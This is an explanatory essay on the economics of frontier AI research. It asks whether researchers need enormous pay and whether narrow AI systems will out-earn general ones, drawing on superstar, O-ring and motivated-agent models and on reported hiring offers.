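# Whether frontier AI research needs very large pay, and whether narrow AI systems will be preferred to general ones

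## The two claims and the argument they form together

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means an AI system that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a few other companies are trying to build it. Most forecasts of when they will succeed depend on technical questions, such as how far today's methods can go with more data and chips. A smaller number depend on economics. People who make these forecasts may accept that AGI is possible, or even near, but doubt that any firm will find it worth the money.

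Two claims support that doubt. The pay claim is that very few people can do frontier AI research, and that they will do it only for enormous sums. Frontier research is work on the most capable AI models of the day, and it happens mostly at a few companies with very large computing budgets. The narrow-systems claim is that firms can earn at least as much from AI systems that each do one job, such as reading medical scans, as from a system that can do any job.

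Arguments of this sort took shape in forum posts between about 2020 and 2022. Some were entries in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder that gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2043 and offered $500,000 for analysis that would shift its estimates far enough. Few firms used large models then. The post *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems* pointed out that most relied on simple ones, because a competent data scientist picks the simplest model that will do the job. General models now sell on a large scale. The International AI Safety Report counted 700 million users, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and more than a billion people use AI today. Pay has risen too. *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026) mentions signing-on bonuses of $100 million that Meta offered to OpenAI's engineers. Some still argue for specialised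 systems, as *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) does.

### From the claims to the conclusion

Put together, the two claims make an argument that runs like this:

1. General AI cannot come about without the work of a small number of researchers whose skills are scarce.
2. Those researchers will do the work only for very large sums.
3. Narrow systems earn as much as general ones and cost less to build.
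4. Firms put their money where they expect the best return.
5. So firms will not fund general AI, or will fund it late, once researchers have become cheaper or the profits from narrow systems have thinned out.

How scarce the researchers are, what pay they would accept and how much each kind of system earns are empirical questions that pay records, hiring outcomes and company accounts can help answer. The conclusion is inferred from the answers and from the assumption that firms pursue the best return. That assumption is roughly true of most firms, but a founder who believes in AGI may fund it at a loss, and so may a government.

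A commenter on *On Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2022 post that questioned how strong the incentives for AGI are, distinguished three beliefs that such discussions tend to mix: that people should not build AGI, that they cannot, and that they will not because narrow AI will be far more useful. The argument above is of the third kind, a claim about what firms will do, so one could not refute it by showing that AGI is technically feasible or support it by showing that AGI is dangerous.

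Let G be the return a firm expects from a general system, W the researchers' pay, K all other development costs, and N the profit the firm expects from its best narrow project. A firm that can afford only one project picks the general system when G − W − K is greater than N. Suppose G is $20 billion, W is $5 billion, K is $10 billion and N is $6 billion. The general system would clear $5 billion, so the firm picks the narrow project. If the researchers' pay were halved, the general system would clear $7.5 billion and the firm would pick it instead.

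A firm with enough money and staff for both projects needs only G − W − K to be greater than zero, and on the original figures it builds both. Equal profits from narrow systems are therefore a reason to drop the general one only where the two compete for capital, computing, researchers or customers. *Practical/economic reasons* assumes this competition when it warns that setting out to create AGI would carry a huge opportunity cost, which is the value of whatever else the firm could have done with the same resources.

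Either W or N can be true without the other. Researchers might require very large pay while general systems earn enough that firms build them anyway. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, a 2022 entry in the Future Fund's contest, argues for N without discussing salaries. It considers it more likely than not that the main technical obstacles to AGI will be overcome within five to ten years, but predicts that 1,000 separate narrow networks would outperform a single AGI given equal data and computing. On this view, people will prove that AGI is possible and then not pursue it.

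The economists Gries and Naudé (2022) reached a similar conclusion without using either claim. Their paper, *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, models AGI as an investment of unknown length whose prospects jump with each breakthrough and drop with each backlash. At every moment, a firm can launch what it has, keep investing or give up. They concluded that the project would be too slow and too expensive for most private firms, so only governments and a few giants such as Google or Alibaba might take it on. The obstacle is the total cost of research and the uncertainty around it, and pay has no special role. They put no figures on the costs or returns, so "too expensive" is their interpretation of the algebra, not a calculated result.

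### What "very large incentives" can mean

The claim that frontier research needs very large incentives conflates three questions: how much the researchers earn, what is the least they would accept, and whether their total pay is large compared with the return the firm expects.

A hypothetical researcher would do the work for $400,000 a year but earns $5 million. The $400,000 is her reservation pay, the lowest pay at which she would take or keep the job. The other $4.6 million is what economists call rent, the part of someone's pay above their reservation pay. CORE Econ's *Unit 6 The firm and its employees*, an economics textbook chapter, gives a lower-paid example. Maria earns $12 an hour but dislikes the effort as much as losing $2 an hour, so the job is worth $10 an hour to her. If she lost it, she would expect 44 weeks of unemployment and then a slightly worse job, which together average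 $8.15 an hour over three years. Her rent is the difference, $1.85 an hour.

Reservation pay is harder to observe than actual pay. The researcher's $5 million pay shows only that her reservation pay is no higher than that.

Her reservation pay also depends on which job is meant. Suppose a rival company offers her $4.8 million for similar work. Her employer now has to pay about that much to keep her, so her reservation pay for her current post has risen to $4.8 million. Her reservation pay for doing frontier research at any company is still $400,000, so she would stay in the field even if every company halved its offers. A manager needs the $4.8 million figure to plan next year's budget, but the $400,000 figure is the relevant one for estimating how much pay it would take to get the research done.

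Scarcity complicates this, because a firm that wants more people has to attract those with better alternatives. CORE Econ illustrates the point with a language school in Paris that pays all its tutors the same wage. At €600 a week the school can keep 20 tutors, at €675 it can keep 50, and at €725 it can keep 70. Going from 50 to 70 adds €17,000 to the weekly wage bill. That is €850 for each extra tutor, although nobody earns more than €725, because the raise also goes to tutors who would have stayed for less. An AI company can negotiate with star researchers one at a time, so it can hire one more without raising everyone's pay. But like the school, it doesn't know the lowest pay each person would accept. Some of the people it pays $5 million may require that much, while others on the same pay would accept less.

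Very high pay per person can still add up to a small total compared with the revenue AI might bring in. A company that employs 1,000 people at $5 million each spends $5 billion a year on them. According to Keep the Future Human, an essay about the race to AGI, labour takes a substantial part of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion, and replacing even a fraction of it with AI would bring in trillions of dollars a year. The $5 billion is half of one per cent of $1 trillion.

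But no company can count on the trillion dollars in revenue. If it sees a 5% chance of earning that much, and expects to keep a tenth of it after running costs, its expected return is $5 billion a year. That equals what it spends on researchers and leaves nothing for training chips. The wage bill can therefore look trivial or ruinous depending on the company's guesses about the probability and the margin, which nobody can check in advance.

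Delay adds to the cost because researchers are paid years before the revenue arrives. In Gries and Naudé's model, a constant yearly research cost C, at an interest rate r, accumulates to (C/r)(e^(rT) − 1) over T years. At 5% interest, $5 billion a year for ten years comes to about $65 billion. The profit needed to make launching worthwhile rises in proportion to this total, so if pay were the only cost, doubling it would double the required profit.

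### General and narrow systems

The argument also depends on where one draws the line between general and narrow systems. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) draws it by what outside users can ask a system to do. A system is general if they can set it a wide, open-ended range of tasks, and narrow if it offers only one task or a small, specified set, however complex it is inside. A system that only recommends videos is therefore narrow, even if it contains trillions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

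Counting an AI system's tasks is difficult because the same work can be described in several ways. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. One could describe its task as social media, translation, or predicting the next fragment of text, and the model looks broader or narrower accordingly. Revenue is a poor substitute for counting tasks. They cite a leaked document in which OpenAI and Microsoft treated a system as general once it generated hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, and remark that by this standard Aladdin, the investment firm BlackRock's trading algorithm, would be far more general than a language model.

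European law uses a description and some judgement to decide which models are general-purpose. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), defines a general-purpose model partly as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The law firm Freshfields explains in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* that the European Commission's guidelines exclude models limited to narrow tasks such as speech transcription, even when their training used enough computing to pass the Commission's threshold.

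A general system need not be AGI. ChatGPT is general in the sense above because anyone can ask it to translate a letter, fix a program or plan a holiday, and it would still be general even if it did all three badly. The prediction that firms will not fund general AI could therefore mean that they will not pay for systems as broad as ChatGPT, or that they will not pay for the further research needed to match people at most work. Sales of today's general systems are direct evidence against the prediction about breadth, but they bear on the prediction about AGI only indirectly, through the money and expectations they create.

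Many products fall between fully narrow and fully general. For example, a legal software company might build a contract review tool from a foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data that people can use directly or adapt to particular tasks. The company fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on data for a particular task or field, in this case perhaps 20,000 contracts that lawyers have marked up. It then builds a simple product that only lets a customer upload a contract and get back a list of risky clauses. The tool is narrow in the tasks it offers, but its training was mostly general, and its command of ordinary English comes from that general training.

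Small changes move the tool along the range. If the company adds a box where customers can type any question about the contract, the tool becomes somewhat broader. If the box then accepts any legal question, and later any question at all, the company is selling a general system, though it would be hard to say exactly when it became one. The company could also make the tool narrower by having the large model label a million clauses and training a much smaller model on those labels, a method called distillation. The small model might only sort clauses into types, even though a general system produced its training data. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) likewise proposes a stage between narrow and general AI. It describes a narrow system as one with well-defined inputs, outputs and behaviour, which fits the clause sorter but not the question box.

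It is also considerably easier to specialise a general model than to extend a specialist model to general use, which usually means rebuilding the system from a more general one, according to *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025). The same work describes a market divided between firms that bear the cost of foundation models and firms that build specialised products on top of them.

That division makes the comparison in the narrow-systems claim harder. The contract tool looks cheap if one counts only the fine-tuning, but much less cheap if one adds a share of the foundation model's cost. If the software company pays for each use of the foundation model, part of every subscription to the narrow product goes to the developer of a general one. If it started from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and adapt, it may pay the developer nothing, and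 somebody else has covered the cost of the general training.

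## The case that frontier research needs very large pay

The strongest argument for very large pay is that so much money depends on one person's judgement. A researcher who plans a large training run decides what tens of thousands of expensive chips will do for months. If she is slightly better at this than the next-best candidate, that small advantage is multiplied by the cost of the whole run. Economists explained how such small differences lead to very large pay decades before AI companies began bidding for researchers.

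### Small differences and large stakes

Sherwin Rosen's 1981 paper *The Economics of Superstars* gave the classic explanation. It considers markets where customers do not accept several mediocre performers in place of one excellent one, and where a performer can reach many more customers at little extra cost. Before recording, an opera singer could fill only one theatre a night, which left work for lesser singers in other towns. The economist Robert Frank notes that fans can now hear their favourite operas at home and watch New York's Metropolitan Opera in theatres around the world, while local companies have been closing. The best singer may be only a little better than the tenth-best, but she can sell many times as many recordings.

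A company can use a training method on every chip it owns at almost no extra cost, much as a label can copy a recording. A singer earns more with every recording she sells, but an AI company owns the methods its staff invent, so a researcher gets a large share of the money only if other companies would bid for her.

*Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008) builds that bidding into a model of chief executives' pay. In the model's simplest form, an executive with talent T raises the value of a firm of size S by C × S × T, where C is a constant for how much talent matters. The same talent therefore adds more value at a larger firm. The largest firm outbids the others for the best executive, the second-largest gets the second-best, and so on. A firm has to pay its executive only enough to stop the next-largest firm from hiring her, not everything she is worth to it, so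 her pay depends on the size of rival firms as well as her own.

Gabaix and Landier fitted the model to 2004 data on large American firms. The firm ranked 250th had a market value of about $25 billion and paid its chief executive about $8 million. Replacing him with the best executive in the country for a year, at the same salary, would have raised the firm's value by only 0.016%, or about $4 million. The best executive nevertheless earns more than six times as much as the 250th. The largest firm in the model is 250 times the size of the 250th, so the same small difference in talent is worth about $1 billion there.

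The model fits recent American data well. Between 1980 and 2003, the market value of large American companies rose sixfold, and so did their chief executives' pay. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat tested the model on later years in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*. Firm values fell by 17% between 2007 and 2009, and pay fell by 28%. Over the next two years, values rose by 19% and pay by 22%. The model fits some other periods and countries badly. American executives' pay hardly changed between 1936 and 1970, and Japanese pay did not keep up with the growth of Japanese firms in the 1980s. Gabaix and Landier suggest that those firms may have promoted from within instead of hiring from each other. AI companies hire from each other, so the model should fit them better, and it implies that researchers' pay will rise and fall with computing budgets.

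This model is also a problem for the argument that high pay will make firms give up on general AI. In the model, a firm never pays an executive more than the value she adds, so high pay cannot by itself make a profitable project unprofitable.

### One weak link

Gabaix and Landier treat each person's contribution as separate. Kremer, in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), considers work in which contributions multiply. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold.

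In Kremer's model, a product requires n tasks, and a worker's skill q is the share of the product's value that survives her work. The final value is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ. With ten tasks and one worker on each, the product keeps 60% of its full value if every worker is at 0.95, and 90% if every worker is at 0.99. If nine are at 0.99 and the tenth is at 0.5, it keeps only 46%. Adding a second worker at 0.5 to the tenth task would not help, because in the model more workers cannot make up for lower skill.

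Suppose a product is worth $1 billion if all ten workers on a team do their jobs right, and the company can replace a worker who succeeds 95% of the time with one who succeeds 99% of the time. If the other nine each succeed 99% of the time, the change adds about $37 million on average. If they each succeed 95% of the time, it adds about $25 million. The strongest team can therefore bid the most for a strong newcomer, so the best people end up working together. They also get more equipment to work with, because they are less likely to waste it.

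A large training run looks like this kind of work. A poor mix of data, an unstable setting or a fault in the network between the chips can spoil it. In *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, an analysis of what AI companies pay, 宁明亮Seerning (2026) estimates that a failed run on tens of thousands of chips can waste tens of millions of yuan in electricity and depreciation within days, and sometimes more than 100 million. The analysis compares high pay to an insurance premium against such failures.

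Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has a similar view of how research teams work. The Stack quotes him as wanting "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head". He has also said that progress takes one or two dozen very strong people, according to The Executive Brief's *Zuckerberg says breakthroughs need a dozen elite AI researchers, not hundreds*. On a team that small, a weak hire does more damage and a strong one is worth more.

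Some mistakes probably do less damage than the O-ring model implies. Developers test ideas on small models first, and they save copies of a large model during training so they can go back to an earlier one. An error that shows up at once might waste a few days of computing. The O-ring model fits better where nobody can tell whether a decision was right until the training run is over, as with some choices about data.

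### What a 0.5% gain is worth

A laboratory that spends $10 billion a year on computing might have to choose between two researchers who are almost equally good. If one would make its computing 0.5% more efficient than the other would, she is worth $50 million a year more to the laboratory.

That figure assumes the gain is certain and lasts for exactly a year. More generally, her extra value is B × g × p × t, where B is the yearly computing budget, g is the gain over the next-best candidate, p is the chance that the gain is real, and t is the number of years before rivals copy it. Her extra value stops growing once the method is widely known, because the next-best candidate can then supply it too. The table leaves out interest and keeps the budget constant.

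| Computing budget per year | Gain over next-best candidate | Chance that the gain is real | Years before rivals copy it | Extra value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.5% | 100% | 1 | $50 million |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 100% | 1 | $5 million |
| $50 billion | 0.5% | 100% | 1 | $250 million |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 100% | 1 | $10 million |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | 20% | 1 | $10 million |
| $10 billion | 0.5% | 100% | 0.25 | $12.5 million |
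| $10 billion | 0.5% | 20% | 0.25 | $2.5 million |
| $50 billion | 1% | 50% | 2 | $500 million |

A $50 million gain is worth only $2.5 million if there is a one-in-five chance that it is real and rivals copy it in three months. But with a large enough budget, nine-figure pay is reasonable even if the company thinks it has only a 50% chance of being right.

Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the same reasoning in July 2025, when a podcast interviewer asked him about Meta's reported offers of $100 million (Lenny's Newsletter, *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*; transcribed in *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann*, 2025). Mann said that Anthropic would gain an incredible amount of money from making its inference (running finished models for customers) 1% or 5% more efficient. He called $100 million over four years "actually pretty cheap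 compared to the value created to the business".

Mann's arithmetic works for a company like Anthropic. A package of $25 million a year pays for itself through a 1% improvement if the company spends $2.5 billion a year on inference, or through a 5% improvement if it spends $500 million. But Mann did not say how often one person makes such an improvement, or how soon a colleague would have found it anyway. If the answer is three months, the researcher has saved the company three months of the extra spending.

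Others compare pay with the total budget. Zuckerberg told The Information that pay for top researchers "is actually still quite small compared to the overall investment" in data centres. In a passage that Siegler quotes, he said that if a company is going to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, it makes sense to "compete super hard" for the 50 or 70 best researchers. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* also argues that a company spending tens of billions on hardware may as well spend a small percentage of that on salaries.

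This shows only that the companies can afford the pay. Electricians' wages are also a small part of the cost of a data centre, but that doesn't justify paying an electrician $25 million a year. To justify paying a researcher that much, a company needs reason to think that she will improve its computing more than the next candidate would, and that the next candidate is much worse or very hard to find.

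### Why so few people qualify

Although much of the theory behind large models is public, the practical knowledge gained from training them is not. *姚星丞之后，AI人才的中间层开始掉价* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), lists things that are hard to learn from papers: how to mix the data, where to look when the model's error rate behaves strangely, how to tell whether a training run is stable, and at what scale a method stops working.

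Chinese researchers call this knowledge a "recipe", according to 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, which compares it to know-how in the early semiconductor industry. Chip makers could never put all their process settings and manufacturing tricks into a patent, and rivals learned them by hiring the engineers. Someone who has tried ten data mixtures that failed can save a new employer from repeating them, though the failures may never appear in a paper.

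High pay cannot quickly create more people with this experience, because they can get it only by working on very large training runs. Only a few companies have enough computing power for such runs, and only a few people lead each one. A full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in computing, so companies are reluctant to let beginners practise. Yao Xingcheng gained his experience at Tencent, where he led pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the company's main language model. Tencent supplied the computing, but it could not stop him from taking his experience to Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up that hired him in 2026.

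Estimates of how many people qualify vary widely:

- Eight people told Reuters in 2025 that the elite numbered somewhere between a few dozen and about a thousand, in a report that Gulf Times carried.
- Mealha (2026), in *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, suggests that perhaps only a few hundred people can build frontier systems at scale.
- A Chinese headhunter quoted by 华尔街见闻 puts the number who can lead a large pretraining project in China at 200.
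- Cursor, which makes programming tools, looks for the 50 people in the world who can do a given job well, its head of recruiting says in 凤凰网's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026).

These are all estimates rather than counts, and they describe different groups, since fewer people can lead a training project than can be useful on one. The Cursor figure illustrates a way of recruiting more than it measures a population. Headhunters have a reason to stress scarcity, because it supports their fees. Still, all the estimates are small compared with the number of engineers who can use or adapt a finished model.

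Frontier researchers may also need a very large offer before they will accept a job. Someone who had turned down an offer from Zuckerberg told Woo, a reporter at The Information, that many early OpenAI employees were already rich from their shares, and that a $25 million offer looked to them like half that after tax. Money means less to people who could already retire, so changing their plans takes more of it. Some researchers also expect AI to take over part of their work and think their skills will earn a premium for only a few more years, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Like professional athletes, they may want to earn a career's worth of pay in a short time.

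This scarcity may not last. 宁明亮Seerning argues that the premium goes to whatever is the narrowest bottleneck at the time, and moves when the bottleneck does. Recipes also spread. 华尔街见闻 reports that some candidates describe their team's methods in job interviews, so a rival can learn part of a recipe without hiring anyone. This shortens t in the formula above. It also means a company may need a researcher most in her first few months, before her new colleagues have learned what she knows.

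### Paying to keep someone from a rival

A company may also pay a researcher more than her work is worth to it, to keep her from working for a competitor. Suppose her work is worth $50 million a year to Laboratory A, which employs her, and would be worth $60 million to Laboratory B. If each bid only what her work was worth to it, B would hire her for a little over $50 million. But A expects to lose another $30 million in sales if she improves B's models, so it will pay up to $80 million to keep her. B stops bidding at $60 million, and A keeps her for slightly more than that, which is over $10 million more than her work is worth to A.

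A laboratory may decide what to offer a researcher by asking how much it would lose if a competitor hired them. Pay can then exceed what the researcher's work brings in, which is the limit in Gabaix and Landier's model. This may be how the largest offers come about, since there is no fair market price to check them against. Both laboratories might be better off if neither bid for the other's staff, but American competition law generally forbids companies to agree on that.

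OpenAI's retention payments fit this explanation. According to the Reuters report, OpenAI offered $2 million bonuses and at least $20 million in extra equity to keep a few top researchers who were interested in joining Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by its former chief scientist. Some had to stay only a year to receive the whole bonus. Researchers with offers from ElevenLabs, which makes voice software, received bonuses of at least $1 million. OpenAI may have paid the first group more to keep them from a closer rival, but it may also have valued them more. Any employer also loses something when a good researcher leaves, wherever she goes.

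A clearer case comes from an unnamed employee of a large Chinese company, quoted by 华尔街见闻. He said his company had identified the ten most important people at a competitor and was trying to hire all of them. If they did not want to join, it would encourage them to start their own companies and help them find investors. Since the company would get no work from these founders, its only immediate benefit from helping them would be a weaker competitor. This is hard to explain as ordinary recruitment, though the account rests on one person.

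Companies can also protect themselves against departures by keeping a spare team. A ByteDance employee told the same publication that the company has two teams of similar ability in its most important research areas, so that the second can carry on if a competitor hires away the first. The spare team costs money, but it makes any one departure less damaging, so ByteDance should be willing to pay less to prevent one.

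Defensive bids raise a researcher's reservation pay for any one post, but not for frontier research as a whole.

### Whether companies bid too much

The main objection is that companies cannot know in advance what a researcher will contribute. A successful model has many contributors, and a candidate who worked on one may have been essential to it or contributed little. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that some researchers are 10,000 times as effective as others, but he did not say how to recognise them.

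Uncertainty about a researcher's value can push the winning bid above that value, even if companies guess correctly on average. Suppose a researcher will add $50 million, and five companies estimate her value at $20 million, $35 million, $50 million, $65 million and $80 million. The average estimate is correct, but the most optimistic company wins, paying just over $65 million, when the second-highest bidder drops out. Economists call this the winner's curse. Experienced bidders allow for it by bidding below their own estimates, which is difficult in a market so new that nobody knows how far off the estimates usually are.

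One company's mistake can also spread. In Gabaix and Landier's model, if 10% of firms decide to pay their executives twice as much as other firms of the same size, the pay of all executives doubles, because the rest have to match the offers or settle for someone worse. If 10% decide to pay half as much, everyone's pay falls by only 9%. Gabaix and Landier derived these figures from the model and did not measure the effect in practice. If something similar holds for AI researchers, a few very large offers, such as those attributed to Meta in 2025, could have raised pay for many researchers who did not receive them. *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that the company's spokesman said those offers had been misrepresented. Paying in shares adds to the risk if boards treat shares as cheaper than cash. In the same model, if all firms believe that pay costs them half its true cost, pay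 doubles.

Some pay has risen too fast to reflect changes in ability. In 虎嗅网's *FA眼中的AI人才战* (2026), an adviser to start-ups reported that the yearly package for new computer science doctorates from China's top universities had risen from 3 million to 5 million yuan in April, and that a month later the best were getting 7 million. According to the article, investors had turned to betting on people because nobody could value AI projects.

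Those who defend high pay can answer that a company doesn't have to be right about each person. If it paid ten researchers $10 million each, got nothing unusual from nine of them and gained $200 million from the tenth, it would still double its money. Poor measurement can also hold top pay down. Gabaix and Landier point out that executives' true abilities surely vary more than the market's estimates of them, so the very best may earn less than they would if firms could identify them. But both replies assume that companies' guesses are about right on average, and companies publish nothing that would let an outsider check.

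Hiring on experience creates a further problem. *Superstars & Mediocrities* (Autor, 2026), a set of lecture slides, covers mediocrity in talent markets alongside the superstar models. Marko Terviö, one of the economists who developed those models, argued that when people can show their talent only on the job, firms will keep paying a premium for known but ordinary performers instead of trying beginners. A firm that tries a beginner bears the risk, and any rival can hire her once she succeeds. A laboratory choosing someone to lead a $100 million training run faces much the same problem. It may sensibly pay $10 million for a person who has led one before, even if several of its junior researchers would have done the job as well for $500,000.

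## The case that researchers are drawn by other rewards

Many people who now earn millions a year from AI research used to do similar work on university salaries. The work has not become more unpleasant as pay has risen, so the lowest pay they would accept may not have risen much either. On this view, most of the increase is economic rent, which companies pay because they are bidding against each other for people who would do AI research anyway.

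*Attention and Money Is All You Need* (2026) follows 42,000 AI researchers over two decades by linking their publications to US Census records of their employers. Among industry scientists who publish, the top 1% now earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap five times as large as in 2001. Yet some of those academics have presumably turned down offers from companies, although others have probably never had one.

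### What scientists give up to publish

Economists measure how much workers value a feature of a job by its compensating differential, which is the pay they give up for a pleasant feature or require for an unpleasant one. If a chemist would take a job for $80,000 if she could publish her results, but would want $100,000 for the same job if she could not, publishing is worth $20,000 a year to her. Such differences are hard to see in ordinary pay data because the best scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom, so a simple comparison between people can make it look as if freedom raises pay.

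Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing the job offers each scientist received. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship at a leading university or medical centre and looking for a long-term job. The main sample had 164 offers to 66 people, according to Williams's MIT lecture notes, *Scientific workforce* (2015). For each offer, Stern recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed researchers to publish, how strongly it encouraged them to, and whether it would let them continue their existing projects.

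Across Stern's whole sample, employers that allowed more scientific freedom seemed to pay slightly more, though the difference could easily have been chance. Among offers made to the same person, those employers offered about 20% less. The pattern held when Stern left out academic jobs, so low university salaries do not explain it.

The discount may understate how much the scientists valued their freedom. Firms may also gain from letting staff publish, for example by keeping in touch with new discoveries, and scientists can bargain for part of that gain. In Stern's model, freedom changes a scientist's pay by γ(φβ − α), where γ is her ability, α is how much she values freedom, β is how much freedom raises the value of her work to the firm, and φ is the share of that gain she captures. Suppose γ is 1, she values freedom at $30,000, freedom makes her work worth $20,000 more to the firm, and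 she captures half of that gain. Her salary is then $20,000 lower, although she would have given up $30,000.

Williams points out another possible explanation, that the biologists were thinking of their careers. Publications show other employers how good a scientist is, so someone who takes $20,000 less today may be doing so to earn more later. This matters for AI, where a well-known paper can lead to a very large job offer.

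Even if the whole discount came from a love of science, it would not bring frontier pay down to ordinary levels, since 20 per cent off $5 million leaves $4 million. Stern studied a few dozen biologists at the start of their careers, and nobody knows whether the percentage would be larger or smaller for people who are already rich.

### Sharing an employer's mission

People may also accept lower pay because they want their employer to succeed. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), modelled this with a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort, e, is the probability of success, and it costs her e²/2. Success is worth π to the employer. It is also worth θ to the worker, apart from any money, if she cares about the employer's mission. The employer cannot observe effort, so it offers a bonus, b, for success.

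The worker chooses effort equal to b + θ because both the bonus and the mission motivate her. The employer's expected gain is (π − b)(b + θ), less any fixed wage. This gain is largest when the bonus is (π − θ)/2, so the best bonus for the employer is smaller when the worker cares more about the mission.

Suppose one unit in the model represents $10 million, and success is worth $6 million to a laboratory. A researcher who doesn't care about the laboratory's mission gets a bonus of $3 million and succeeds 30% of the time. A researcher who values success at $2 million gets a smaller bonus, $2 million, and succeeds more often, 40% of the time.

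The same researcher might care much less about a different laboratory's mission. Someone who worries about AI's dangers may work hard for a company that seems cautious but want a larger bonus to work as hard for one that seems reckless. In the model, people end up working for employers who share their aims, because both sides gain more from such a match. It also follows that a company that abandons its mission will have to pay the same staff more.

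Besley and Ghatak think that many people who care about a cause want to work on it themselves, and that taking the highest-paying job and donating the money is a poor substitute.

This assumes that the worker has no very good alternative. When she has one, the bonus becomes √(2(u − w)) − θ, where u is the value to her of her best alternative and w is her fixed wage. Suppose the fixed wage is zero and both researchers could take a job elsewhere worth $1.25 million to them after allowing for the effort it takes. The laboratory now has to offer a bonus of $5 million to the researcher who does not share its mission and $3 million to the one who does. The bonus for the researcher who shares the mission has risen by half, although she cares about it as much as before.

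An employer can now pay researchers who care about its mission $2 million less than rivals offer. That discount would stay the same if rival offers rose much further, so it would become a smaller share of pay. Researchers can therefore care a great deal about a mission and still earn enormous sums, because their employer has to come within $2 million of what others would pay.

Besley and Ghatak also assume that workers are equally able, whereas in the superstar models workers differ in ability. If only ten people can lead a large training run and none of them shares a laboratory's aims, the laboratory cannot save money by hiring someone who does.

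### What AI researchers get besides money

Computing power is a reward that few employers can offer. Some areas of computing research increasingly require GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run, and more of that capacity is now in industry, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). Anyone who wants to study how the largest models behave during training has to join one of a few companies. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) describes a large gap in computing power between universities and companies, and cites an estimate that 70% of new PhDs go straight into industry. The computing power probably attracts some of them, but the pay does too.

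Researchers seem willing to give up salary for better resources. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) used a survey that asked professors in all major fields of science, at about 150 American institutions, how much salary they would trade for more research funding. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for each extra dollar. In their model, researchers who expect to produce more with the funding will give up more salary for it. These expectations vary so much that, within a field, estimated productivity at the 90th percentile was about 52 times that at the 10th. If AI researchers are similar, the most ambitious may be the easiest to attract with computing resources.

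At the median rate, $1 million of computing would be worth $100,000 in salary. But the professors were answering hypothetical questions, and someone who would give up $100,000 for the first $1 million of computing would probably not give up $10 million for $100 million of it.

Most of the evidence on colleagues and choice of problem comes from outside frontier AI. Stern found that employers paid less when they offered excellent colleagues or let scientists choose their own projects. ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job* reports that high-ability graduates at start-ups earned roughly 20% less than similar graduates at established firms. They valued autonomy and the chance to work on new technology. Start-ups could pick the best applicants because so many people wanted these jobs. Shares might make up some of the pay difference for those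 whose start-up succeeded.

Firms may find it harder to offer researchers the freedom to choose their own problems as research gets closer to a product. Williams describes a model by the economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein in which a drug worth $10 billion has to pass ten stages of research. If each stage has an even chance of success, the idea is worth less than $10 million at the first stage, before costs. A few high salaries could use that up, so it makes sense to let scientists follow their own interests in return for lower pay. At the last stage the idea is worth $5 billion, and the firm would rather pay scientists more to do as they are told. A laboratory preparing its next commercial AI system is closer to the last stage.

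Recruiters also report that money alone does not always attract candidates. 凤凰网 describes how Cursor, which makes programming tools, learned that a sought-after candidate had trained as a classical violinist and found an unusual string instrument as a gift. The gift was cheap, but the recruiter said the thought behind it was what counted. According to the article, the best engineers may have large offers from several companies at once, and choose by mission, team and how well a company understands them. Engineers would be expected to choose this way if the offers were about equally large, so this does not show that anyone would join the better team for a tenth of the money.

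Publishing seems to matter less to AI researchers than to the biologists Stern studied. *Attention and Money* found that researchers who moved to industry published less and patented more. Either they cared less about publishing, or pay and computing more than made up for the loss. If an academic on $300,000 would give up 20% of her pay to publish, a company that barred publishing would have to offer her $375,000. The extra $75,000 is small compared with the $1.5 million pay gap at the top.

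The hardest reward to price is the chance to act on one's beliefs about AI's benefits and dangers. In the July 2025 interview in which Ben Mann defended $100 million packages, he said that colleagues at Anthropic had turned Meta down because the best they could hope for there was to make money, while at Anthropic they could affect the future of humanity. As a founder of Anthropic, Mann has a reason to say this, but the refusals are consistent with researchers caring strongly about the mission. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) recommends that scientific institutions rely on mission and collaboration instead of trying to match such pay. This will work only if enough researchers feel as Mann's colleagues apparently do.

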